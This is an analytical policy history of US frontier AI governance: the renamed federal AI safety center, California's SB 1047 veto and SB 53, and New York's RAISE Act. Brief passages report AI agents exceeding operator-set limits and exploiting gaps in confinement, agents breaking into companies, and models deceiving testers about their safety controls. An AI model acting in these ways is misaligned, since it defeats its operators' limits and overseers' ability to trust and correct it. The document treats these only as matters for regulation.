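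The center is still active. On October 16 it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count, because the agent itself must have departed from its task. The agencies advise developers to use independent external auditors and to expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their confinement. The practices return to loss of control, which Lutnick had left off the list in 2025. Outside researchers had urged governments for years to prepare for it, but the practices came out after AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, and the break-ins are the more likely reason for the timing.

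### Why the institute survived

The institute's founders left a working method, and the Trump administration kept it. The 2026 agreements follow the pattern of the 2024 ones, including their voluntary terms. But Kelly had left before Lutnick made his decision, and he had no obligation to the founders. Their work gave him something worth keeping, but it doesn't explain why he kept it.

Developers wanted one federal counterpart. In October 2024 Biden made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing, and Lutnick later made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact", although their administrations agreed on little else about AI. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. Musk's company xAI signed a testing agreement with it weeks before Musk lobbied against the May order, which suggests that he accepted voluntary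 tests at Commerce but opposed a bigger role for the government. The developers' support did not produce a law in 2024, however, and it has not produced a larger budget.

National security best explains the most important decision, made in June 2025, to rename the institute rather than abolish it. Lutnick had described his predecessors' safety work as a cover for regulation, and the tasks he kept were almost all about weapons, cyberattacks and foreign rivals. The developers' wishes help explain why the office stayed inside Commerce and why cooperation with it stayed voluntary. But security concerns did not make the center indispensable. When Mythos gave the government a pressing reason to test models, Trump put the NSA in charge of deciding which ones mattered.

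## Sponsoring legislation in California, from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

British and American officials founded their AI safety institutes without a legislative vote. In California, outside organizations wanted a statute, which takes longer to win and is harder to undo. Three of them sponsored SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two of the three sponsors and a new partner then sponsored SB 53, another Wiener bill that required much less, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Because so much stayed the same between the two attempts, the differences are good evidence of what Newsom needed before he would sign.

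### What a bill's sponsor does

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outsider who has found a legislator to carry a proposal. The legislator who introduces the bill, called the sponsor in Congress, is called its author. The political scientist Mary Kroeger studied the legislature's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40 percent of the bills introduced listed a sponsor, as did over 60 percent of those that became law. In the 2013–14 session, 67 percent of sponsored bills became law, compared with 43 percent of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*.

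Sponsors may pick bills that are likely to pass. Kroeger found that sponsorship was still related to passage after she matched bills on several other characteristics, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out.

A sponsor may bring anything from a rough idea to a complete text, but the Office of Legislative Counsel drafts every bill, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. The author's staff then revise whatever the sponsor wrote, work on amendments and look for supporters. Outsiders can rarely find out who did what. Neither house requires legislators to disclose that a bill has a sponsor or which words the sponsor wrote, and lobbying reports only name the bills an organization worked on, KQED reports. An official listing as sponsor is therefore good evidence that a group had access to the bill's author, but not that it wrote any particular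 clause.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode (then Encode Justice). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the bill at its most ambitious, when it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train.

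Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that named the tests the developer would run. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents, and from 2028 they needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

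The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Since the bill only covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing, the maximum for a first violation was always above $10 million. He could act only if the model had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, would oversee the system. The bill would also start work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

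The drafters had clearly read Executive Order 14110, because they defined a computing cluster using the order's unusual pair of figures for network speed and computing capacity.

*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that on August 15, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury in response to industry advice. He kept the board. The Senate had passed the earlier version 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate then approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9.

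### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of how people used it. He wrote that any California law should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

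Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He thought California might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection to a size test probably didn't decide the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of the developer's revenue. But SB 53 requires less of developers above the threshold. It has no ban on release, no mandatory shutdown capability and no new regulator. Newsom began his veto message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was worried about driving them away. The sponsors of SB 1047, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California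 Action, used the same figure in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to argue that the veto had set back responsible AI development around the world.

The sponsors promised to keep working on legislation. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor, and its president said that the bill "missed the mark in key ways" but that efforts to promote AI safety were critical (CalChamber, 2024). Both sides therefore expected another bill.

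### The working group and the July rewrite

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom also announced on the day of the veto that leaders in the field would help the state. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released its final report on June 17.

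The report endorsed no bill. It argued for "trust but verify," meaning that governments should make developers disclose what they know about their models' risks, and outsiders should be able to check. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on smoking and cancer. It also recommended independent assessment, because a developer can only disclose what it has found out.

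Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the draft came out, initially without the contentious parts of SB 1047. Until July the bill was mainly about CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, but that vote is weak evidence of support for regulating developers, because the bill did not yet include the duty to publish safety plans.

He added that duty on July 8, three weeks after the final report. By then the co-sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project. In a joint announcement the next day, they presented the amendments as turning the working group's recommendations into law (Encode AI, 2025). They included endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and noted that the U.S. Senate had just rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

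### The report's recommendations and the bill's clauses

Secure AI Project and other groups sent the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection a letter matching four of the working group's recommendations to clauses of SB 53. The committee added more matches in its July 16 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table also includes the earlier versions of these clauses from SB 1047, which neither document covers at length.

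| Working group's recommendation | Nearest provision in SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their models' risks and how they reduce them | A written safety protocol, with a redacted copy for the public | A published safety framework |
| Developers disclose the tests they run before release | Developers assess each model and keep the results | A published report with each new model |
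| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers report within 15 days, and members of the public may report |
| Legal protection for employees who report dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who report violations of the bill | Protection covers violations and substantial dangers to the public |
| Independent outsiders assess the risks | Mandatory audits | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors |
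| Officials can update the thresholds or replace compute with another measure | State officials update the threshold | The Department of Technology advises, and the legislature decides |
| Caution about thresholds based on the developer's size | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |

Most of these ideas were in SB 1047 before the working group existed. The group's own contributions to SB 53 are narrower and include the channel for reports from the public and the wider protection for employees.

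The closest match between the working group's report and the bill was in a clause left out of the final law. The report said that thresholds differ in "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". The July version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, and required him to consider whether a developer could know in advance that the law would apply, how complex that would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are the same three criteria in the same order, so whoever drafted the clause almost certainly had the report at hand.

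SB 53 includes a revenue test, contrary to the report. The working group thought that a test of company size could miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cover large firms that had only begun to experiment with AI. The committee added the revenue test to spare start-ups and set the threshold at $100 million, which Anthropic had used in a proposal of its own that month.

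The recommendations that the committee and Secure AI Project quoted include nothing like CalCompute. It was carried over from SB 1047, and Economic Security California Action was a sponsor of both bills. Its affiliate, Economic Security Project, explained in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control most of the computing power needed for advanced AI, and that a public cluster would give researchers and start-ups an alternative.

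### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

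A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and can do this in the system card that developers usually issue with a model. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

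All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers must also report a system's deception if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, gives the example of a system that lies in testing about how well its safety controls work. Wiener's office called this requirement the first of its kind in the world.

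Companies may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell the employee who made a report every month what they have done about it.

The CalCompute part of the law creates a 14-member consortium of academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts. If the legislature provides the money, the consortium must design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

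### What the bill lost between July and September

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 again on September 11, six days after the bill's last amendment, and wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Committee's version, July | Final version, September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
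| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
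| Theft of a model's weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model reaching one of the company's danger thresholds for the first time | A reportable incident | Not on the list of incidents |
| Full duties apply to developers with | More than $100 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

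A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and without required public risk assessments, the public will now learn about the risks only if the company volunteers the information. The change to incident reports also removes an early warning. Companies no longer have to tell the state about the theft of a model's weights if it hasn't caused harm, even though a theft by a foreign government might not harm anyone for years.

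Contractors had particular reason to want protection because companies often hire outside specialists to look for dangerous behavior in their models. The committee acknowledged that these testers and any auditors would now have no protection under the new law.

By contrast, the sponsors lost less from the cut in the maximum penalty than it may seem. Under the July version of the bill, only a developer that knowingly endangered people's lives or created a catastrophic risk, and had done so before, could face $10 million. The limit was $1 million for a first violation of that kind, $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody, and $10,000 for an unknowing one, with 30 days to correct a first mistake. The final bill has a single limit of $1 million and requires the court to consider the severity of the violation. The limit therefore rose tenfold for a company that deliberately fails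 to publish a required document but endangers nobody. Business groups complained that a developer could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". Even so, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and SB 1047 would have allowed at least ten times as much for a first violation that caused harm.

How much the bill lost also depends on which version it is compared with. Wiener's July 8 text had no audits, no revenue test and no figure for the penalty. The committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added all three on July 16, arguing that companies should not evaluate themselves. The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks. The July 8 text did include protection for contractors, public risk assessments and the attorney general's power to revise the definitions, so Wiener and his sponsors gave up more of their own proposal on those points.

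Many of the cuts respond to a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. Wiener agreed to their requests to limit the attorney general's power, let companies rely on their existing model cards, drop harms that arose from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and exclude information already available to the public. He refused them a 60-day period to correct violations and a more flexible deadline for incident reports. The bill also left out contractors, which went further than the letter had asked. The trade groups had objected to calling contractors employees, but had suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have protected both groups. Either somebody asked privately for more, or the drafters found it simpler to leave contractors out.

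The trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no votes against SB 53 in committee or on the floor before the end of August. The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

### How much the sponsors, the senator and the experts contributed

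Wiener and the sponsors had put safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute into a bill before Newsom appointed his experts. The July version of SB 53 kept SB 1047's term, "safety and security protocol". But developers had written voluntary safety frameworks before either bill, so the sponsors' contribution was to propose that the state require them.

The bill takes its structure from SB 1047 and its criteria for updating the threshold from the working group. Secure AI Project's letter cites the exact subparagraph of the July bill that it traced to a sentence in the report. One would expect such detailed knowledge from an organization that had helped with the drafting, but a careful reader could have made the same connection. No public document shows which of the three sponsors wrote what.

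The sponsors' access is easy to establish because Wiener listed them on both bills. Their formal position brought SB 1047 to the governor's desk but did not prevent his veto.

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is the best available guide to what would have happened without each factor. Wiener was the author of both bills, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, and the legislature passed both comfortably, so none of this can explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The comparison fits the Center for AI Safety's three reasons for SB 53's better prospects: milder demands, the working group's report and Anthropic's endorsement. The report let Newsom sign a frontier AI law without seeming to reverse himself, even though it didn't settle the details. Trade groups quoted it against the revenue test and detailed disclosure, while the sponsors quoted it in favor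 of the bill.

Wiener gave the governor's experts most of the credit. His office's press release describes the bill as enacting their recommendations and names the sponsors in one sentence at the end. He had reason to, because the bill was awaiting Newsom's signature and the governor was more likely to sign a bill he could call his own. That description is also hard to reconcile with the parts of the bill that came from SB 1047 or contradicted the experts' report.

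A California frontier law in 2025 would have been much less likely without Wiener, who revived the subject just over three months after the veto. The sponsors probably mattered most in the same period. They had promised on the day of the veto to try again, and they could supply an author with text, experts and supporters while the working group was still writing. By September the committee's list of supporters had more than 50 entries, though it overstates the coalition's breadth a little because Encode appears three times under different names. It is harder to say whether Wiener would have dropped the subject without the sponsors. He had taken it up twice, so they probably contributed more to the bill's content and momentum than to its existence. A single sponsor's influence looks strongest on CalCompute, because Economic Security California Action backed it through both bills and nobody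 cited the governor's experts for it.

Newsom and his experts set the limits on what the law could require. After the veto, every side knew that another bill with a ban on release would fail, and the report offered disclosure as an alternative Newsom could accept. The business groups then narrowed the bill further.

### Voluntary promises and binding ones

Critics of SB 53 can argue that it achieved little, since it mostly requires companies to do what they had already promised. Among its supporters, Encode and Wiener's office both said that it "codifies" the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Secure AI Project told the committee that the bill's demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The law sets no safety standard, so a company that publishes a framework with weak precautions complies as long as it follows that framework.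 Wiener's office also stressed that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

SB 53's supporters had a political reason to make the bill sound modest. In 2024 the committee defended SB 1047 with the same argument, that its risk assessments resembled those developers claimed to carry out, but the governor still vetoed it. Wiener's office describes the commitments as promises to test models and adopt safety protocols, and some of SB 53's duties go further. Companies now have to report incidents to a public office, send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, and run a channel for anonymous complaints.

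Where the law repeats a promise companies had already made, it mainly changes what happens when they break it. Before SB 53, a developer that skipped a test it had promised faced embarrassment if anyone found out. Now the attorney general can sue it for failing to follow its own framework or for making materially false statements about doing so. Because the duty applies even when competitors cut corners, it also reduces the pressure on a company to do the same. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that AI companies had faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

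Companies can also promise less when their promises are enforceable. The trade groups had warned in July that a developer should not have to use a particular safeguard just because its published protocol mentioned it. A company's lawyers can avoid this by describing its safeguards in general terms. The final bill makes that easier because it dropped the July requirement to describe them "in specific detail". The audits would have helped, because the auditor had to report any part of a protocol that was too vague to check. Without them, the attorney general has to rely on the company's own documents, or on an employee who comes forward, to determine whether the company has kept its promises.

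A company can still weaken its framework under the law, but it must publish the weaker version and explain the change. In a voluntary system, it could have made the change without telling anyone. This is a small gain for the sponsors, who had wanted a state board and a ban on releasing dangerous models, but it lets journalists, legislators and rival companies compare the new version with the previous one.

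## New York's RAISE Act and the governor's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI bill, on June 12, 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. New York's bill was the stricter of the two. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it until December, when SB 53 was already law, and she proposed replacing its text with California's. The RAISE Act ended up as a version of SB 53 with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a new state office.

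### A bill descended from SB 1047

Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan in the State Assembly, wrote the bill, and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried it in the Senate. In New York, only legislators can sponsor bills, not outside organizations. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and spent almost five years at the data-analysis company Palantir, so he needed less technical help than most legislators would. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), he says that he sent a draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and another in December, published the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June. He credits industry's comments and the support of academics but mentions no advocacy group.

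According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he thought the companies had broken the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House by skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety reports.

California's legislature was still debating SB 1047 when Bores started drafting. After Newsom's veto, Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reported that Bores hoped to bring back some of the bill's ideas while answering the objections to it. The bill Gounardes introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), includes SB 1047's "safety and security protocol", the term "critical harm", the 72-hour deadline, annual audits, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It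 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and new state regulator.

The best evidence of outside influence on the RAISE Act is that much of what three advocacy organizations had campaigned for as sponsors of SB 1047 in California also appeared in Bores's bill. Direct help is harder to document. *Frontier Model Safety* records that Bores presented the bill at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, but he had already written it by then.

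### What the bill lost before the vote

When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote that AI companies needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) shows that the legislature removed the third-party review and the employee protection before it passed the bill. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists both among the provisions Hochul's amendments removed, but the bill that reached her contained neither.

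In *The RAISE Act*, an interview for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in the spring of 2025, Bores said he had accepted "probably 90%" of the changes industry had sent him. He also said the employee section filled a gap, because it protected people who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law. His office later said that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in that section.

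The maximum fines changed too. In March, they were 5 percent of everything the developer had spent on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later violations. By June, they were $10 million and $30 million, which were lower limits for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. A company that had spent $2 billion would have faced up to $100 million for its first violation under the March text.

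### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's June text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It kept the March thresholds for a frontier model and also covered some smaller models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a larger one's outputs to get similar abilities cheaply.

Before deploying such a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime the model committed with no meaningful human involvement. The bill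 counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. Bores told the host of The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted internal use covered because he thought more of the risk was coming from there.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The theft of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, or a model acting without a user's request counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

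### Lobbying from June to December

The best-documented opponent is the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found state records of contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms to lobby for the group in Albany and elsewhere in the state. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 of that on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads supplied a form letter to the governor, and one lobbying contract provided for "grassroots mobilization".

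The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. The documented spending is much smaller, and the contracts were not only for this bill. But the figures cover only one group and stop in the autumn, and the sponsors may also have been counting spending by the super PAC that had made Bores's congressional campaign its first target.

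Trade associations made the public case against the bill. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act and Support New York AI Innovators* that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and punish developers for what criminals do with their tools. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university computing project, if models were inherently dangerous. The patchwork argument had more success than the others because Bores partly agreed with it. He told The Cognitive Revolution's host that one standard was "way better" than several, and that he and legislators in about five other states, who shared a group text, were happy to copy whoever passed a law first. No state had passed a frontier law at the time, but California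 did four months later.

The bill's supporters were more varied. Transformer lists labor groups, start-ups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, and cites a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the legislation. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, signed a coalition letter in November and organized another with ParentsTogether, a family advocacy group. More than 150 parents signed the second letter, including some who had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media. The bill's definition of critical harm, with its threshold of 100 casualties, did not cover cases like theirs. The parents asked Hochul on December 12 to sign the bill "as passed", three days after she had sent the sponsors her replacement.

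### How a governor can rewrite a bill after it passes

In most states a governor can only sign a bill, veto it or let it lapse into one of those outcomes. New York governors also use chapter amendments, which Bores and MultiState describe in much the same way:

1. Both houses pass the bill. The governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act once the legislature delivers it, but delivery can come months after the vote.
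2. The governor's office sends the sponsors a "redline", a copy of the bill marked with the changes she wants.
3. The sponsors and legislative leaders negotiate. They know that she can veto the bill if they refuse.
4. If they agree, she signs the bill exactly as it passed and records the agreement in a memo.
5. When the legislature returns in January, it introduces a second bill containing the agreed changes. It passes that bill, and the governor signs it.

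Bores had told his podcast audience that this was an advantage because he could update the definitions if the technology changed between June and December. It also gave opponents six more months, during which they had to persuade only one person.

Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, although it was expected to be replaced. It was due to take effect 90 days later, on March 19, 2026, and she signed the replacement on March 27. New York therefore seems to have formally had the stricter law, including the ban on dangerous releases, for about a week.

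### Hochul's redline and the negotiation

On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors a redline that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky broke the story in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two people who had reviewed the document. Bloomberg Government, which saw the changes, confirmed it in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). The rewrite dropped the release ban and the distillation clause, gave developers 15 days to report incidents, and capped every fine at $1 million.

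One of Lapowsky's sources summarized the message to the sponsors as "Take it or leave it." Another saw little difference between signing the new text and vetoing the old one, because the large developers already had to obey SB 53 in California. New York would mostly add a second attorney general who could sue them.

In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her criticism was fair, since the June text relied heavily on the words "reasonable" and "appropriate". A researcher at the think tank Data & Society had told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read them. But lack of clarity doesn't explain why Hochul also replaced the 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one or cut the fines.

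Hochul's critics pointed to her fundraising. David Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry association, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000, so both sides were paying for access and the donations do not by themselves explain her choice. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

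It's also unclear how closely the governor followed industry's instructions. Dayen cites a Tech:NYC representative who wanted the bill to look more like California's, whereas Lapowsky's sources said the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording in negotiations. Both accounts may be true of different clauses. Either way, California's law was a simple option for a governor who wanted to sign an AI safety law without a fight, because another Democratic governor had just signed it and the industry could live with it.

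The sponsors refused the redline at first, and the talks stalled. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what they won back before she signed. Developers would again have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they had good reason to believe one had happened. Safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while SB 53 only requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. California's drafters had removed a similar requirement for specific detail from SB 53 that summer. The sponsors also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

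### The June bill, SB 53 and the final law

The legislature carried out the agreement through S 8828, which repeals the June text and replaces it with a new article. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Result for the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, including costly distilled models | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Lost |
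| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Saved |
| What counts as an incident | Events that show an increased risk, even if nobody is hurt | Mostly events that have caused harm, plus dangerous deception by a model | Same as SB 53 | Lost |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly lost |
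| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | Lost |
| Independent audits | None (annual in the March text) | None | None | Dropped before the vote |
| State office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office that can write rules, paid for by large developers | Gained |

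The sponsors kept their shorter reporting deadline but not their list of events that must be reported. Under the June text, a developer would probably have had to report a theft of its model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The amended law, the New York State Senate's S 8828, uses SB 53's narrower rule, which covers a theft only if it causes death or injury. The shorter deadline matters most when a model deceives its developer, the only event on the new list that must be reported even if it causes no harm.

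The definition of deployment also changed, with less public notice, and now means making a model available to someone outside the company. A developer must still send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, as in California. But the law no longer bars it from using a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

Like California's, the revenue test misses well-funded laboratories with little revenue. According to Lapowsky, the sponsors had included the distillation clause to catch companies like DeepSeek. The R Street coalition had raised a question about Empire AI, and the final law exempts the project by name, the opposite of what the coalition wanted.

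The new office has no equivalent in SB 53. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the office's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the fine for failing to file at $1,000 a day. New York cannot stop a company from running a model on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

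The office can also write regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". Both law firms treat this power as one of the main differences from California, where the agency that receives the reports has no such general authority. Starting in 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

### A stricter copy or a ceiling

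The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, both presented the result as a win. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their claims have some merit when the final law is compared with Hochul's redline. Her redline gave companies 15 days to report safety incidents, set penalties at $1 million and did not require detailed safety frameworks. The final law requires reports within 72 hours and detailed frameworks, raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, and creates an office that can make rules. The law would not include these changes if the industry had been able to insist on the exact terms of California's SB 53.

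The comparison with the redline overstates the sponsors' gains, though, because the redline was an opening bid. SB 53 is a better baseline because the companies already had to follow it. Compared with that law, the sponsors won a deadline 12 days shorter, up to $2 million more in fines for a repeat violation, and the office. None of these limits what a model may be able to do when a company releases it.

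Supporters of the ceiling reading can also point to how industry now uses SB 53. After the veto of SB 1047, California's trade groups fought SB 53 until the end. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that once Newsom had signed it, lobbyists in Albany argued for bringing New York's bill closer to it because companies needed uniform rules. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signed act as aligned "largely with California's AI law", and the compliance publication GRIP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it. Hochul praised the law for creating a "unified benchmark" between the two states.

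SB 53 may have helped the RAISE Act too. In October 2025 Transformer reported that insiders thought a veto unlikely, especially after California had acted. With a law to copy, the governor had less reason to reject the bill. But SB 53 also gave her a replacement for the sponsors' text. If California had still been debating in December, she would have had to negotiate that text clause by clause or veto it. She might well have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

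California's law looks more like a ceiling on the duties that limit developers most. Hochul accepted tougher procedures than California's but refused the release ban and the wider coverage, and she kept only a fraction of the higher fines. Industry did not win completely either, because she gave an agency the power to add to the rules without a new vote. The governor appoints the agency's head, so how far New York moves beyond California depends largely on the office that chose California's text.

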